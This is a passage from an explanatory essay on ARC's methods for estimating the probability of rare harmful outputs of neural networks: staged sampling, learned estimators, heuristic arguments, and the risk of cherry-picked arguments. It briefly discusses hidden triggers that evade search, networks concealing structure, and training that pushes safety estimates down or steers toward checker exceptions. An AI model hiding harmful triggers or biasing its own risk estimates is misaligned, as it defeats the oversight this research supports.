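The same work introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations, keeps those in which the target token's score is closest to being the highest, and makes varied copies of them. It then repeats these steps with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with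 the recombination method on the two-layer model.

The ranking reversed under penalties that treat underestimates as more serious. Wu and Hilton's penalty, for example, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The recombination method did better under these penalties because it tends to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more may be right for someone checking for catastrophes, but which method counts as most accurate for rare outputs depends on the penalty.

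Neither activation method is mechanistic by ARC's standard, since both fit a distribution to sampled activations. The staged method's worst underestimates were on hexadecimal strings, because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. Wu also tried methods closer to covariance propagation, which derive the distribution layer by layer, but they performed poorly because the real activations were far from Gaussian. Cumulant propagation's advantage on random networks has therefore not yet carried over to trained language models.

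Importance sampling can also miss very rare outputs, which Wu illustrates with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Any search for examples would likewise miss a harmful behaviour whose trigger was this well hidden.

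More recent methods fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's response instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 responses agreed with plain sampling of 10,000 responses for most prompts in StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests. Plain sampling at that scale cannot confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about rarer responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) still samples from the original model but devotes more of the sampling to partly written responses that look informative.

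Wu and Hilton's experiment and the repeat of it show that methods which examine the network in question can beat plain sampling, but that the best of these methods still make large errors on the rarest outputs. Neither experiment included an estimator trained on other networks, so they don't show how a learned estimator would compare.

### What learned estimators can already do

The reason to learn an estimator is that hand-designed rules do not yet cover most trained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method could match any other estimation procedure if it had access to the training history. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. But they have guarantees only for networks with random weights. ARC has said it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a computation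 and using it to improve an estimate.

There are some small exceptions. Fischer and colleagues used cumulants to train small image classifiers. Wu and colleagues, who cite that work, trained small recurrent networks to find the second-largest number in a list. For any sampled list, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the answer, so gradient descent can't optimize sampled accuracy directly. Wu's deductive estimate of accuracy varies smoothly with the weights. Training on it often produced more accurate networks than training on the standard loss, although some sampling-based objectives did better still. The method relies on special properties of this task, so a new task would need a new estimator.

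Learned predictors explain more than 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy among tens of thousands of small trained networks. A learned estimator is therefore probably the more useful choice today for estimating an ordinary average on a network from a familiar training process. This record is much less reassuring for rare failures, because the estimator had no reliable labels for them to learn from.

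Learning part of the answer can also make a calculation more efficient. ARC considers inputs from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3. Estimating the mean from a large sample and then calculating the probability gives a squared error nearly 70 times smaller than using the fraction of the same inputs that exceed 3. But if the true distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the calculated probability stays wrong however many inputs we collect.

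### Learned arguments with a fixed estimator

A compromise is to learn the arguments and keep the estimator fixed. Gradient descent or another method searches for a set of arguments Π about the new network, and a hand-designed estimator computes G(Y | Π). If G is linear and respects proofs, these properties hold for every Π and every network, so a poor search makes the estimates less accurate but can't make them incoherent.

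This guarantee requires all the estimates to use the same arguments. In the example of the twenty digits, with no proofs, the estimate of the sum is 90. If a separate search supplies the proof for each digit when we ask about that digit, the twenty individual estimates add up to 78. Linearity holds for each fixed Π, but the system's estimates of the digits are inconsistent with its estimate of their sum.

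Wu gives an example that shows how much an estimate depends on the arguments. A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 9. There are (9!)⁹ ways to fill the boxes correctly. If one of these is chosen at random, any given row or column is also correct with probability 9!/504³, or about 0.0028. Treating all 18 rows and columns as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 valid grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

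The missing argument is that if two of the three rows passing through the same three boxes are correct, the third must be too. When we calculate the probability exactly for each group of three rows or three columns, and presume independence only between the six groups, the estimate rises to 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 1 per cent of the truth. Both calculations presume independence, and the one additional argument accounts for a difference of more than 17 orders of magnitude.

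For a neural network, Wu suggests building the argument during training, much as ARC would update its advice at each step. The argument can start empty because the initial weights are random. Observing all of training may be necessary, because the finished weights might conceal the network's structure. Many cryptographers believe that one can conceal a program's structure by rewriting it so that no fast method can extract anything from the new version except its outputs. Wu hopes that a single step of gradient descent can't hide much, because it follows only the local slope of the loss.

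The resulting argument could be as large as the network, and no person would need to understand it. Wu argues that it wouldn't have to explain a part of the network whose weights didn't change meaningfully during training, because the network probably can't base a harmful strategy on that part's exact behaviour.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, divides this plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and usually managed to explain them, so gradient descent might also be able to explain what it finds. He thinks the second bet is more likely to fail than succeed. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most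 ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Cherry-picked arguments

Even if a search can find good arguments, it may select misleading ones. Wu warns that carefully chosen arguments might lead G to arbitrary wrong estimates. The arguments needn't be false for this to happen. Among the twenty digits, nine are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Supplying only the proofs for these nine gives an estimate of 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The other eleven digits add up to 18, and supplying only their proofs gives 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Both estimates are consistent with every proof supplied, but the true sum is 78.

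Someone who knew how the first set of proofs was chosen would realise that the missing digits are all between 0 and 4. Estimating each at 2 gives 82, which is much closer. G doesn't make this inference, because Christiano and colleagues want it to incorporate only the arguments it receives. Correcting for the selection would require another argument, about the search.

Training can produce this bias without any intent to deceive. In ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, an argument showing that the conditions always occur together would raise the estimate a trillionfold. If developers reward a search for producing low estimates, the search will tend to leave that argument out.

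A mechanistic estimator is hard to mislead with cherry-picked samples, because each observed output corrects the estimate only for that input. Structural arguments are riskier because each one can change the estimate for a huge number of inputs.

One possible safeguard is to run two searches, one for arguments that raise the estimate and one for arguments that lower it, and give G both sets. In the example with digits, the two sets together contain all twenty proofs and give exactly 78. A wide gap between the estimates from each set alone would suggest that the answer depends heavily on which arguments are selected. But if both searches miss an important argument, the two estimates could agree and still be wrong.

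Wu also discusses a conjecture by Eric Neyman about whether a checker can resist misleading arguments. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits without merging any two, and the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random rearrangement each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The expected number of exceptions is therefore about 2ⁿ, and the chance of no exceptions is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

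The conjecture is that there is a fast checker that accepts some short argument for every circuit with this property, but accepts no argument for 99 per cent of random circuits. Requiring the checker to reject every argument for every circuit without the property would imply that NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The conjecture therefore allows the checker to accept misleading arguments for 1 per cent of random circuits. That may be tolerable for circuits drawn at random, but training that rewards networks for having an argument the checker accepts could steer towards those exceptions.
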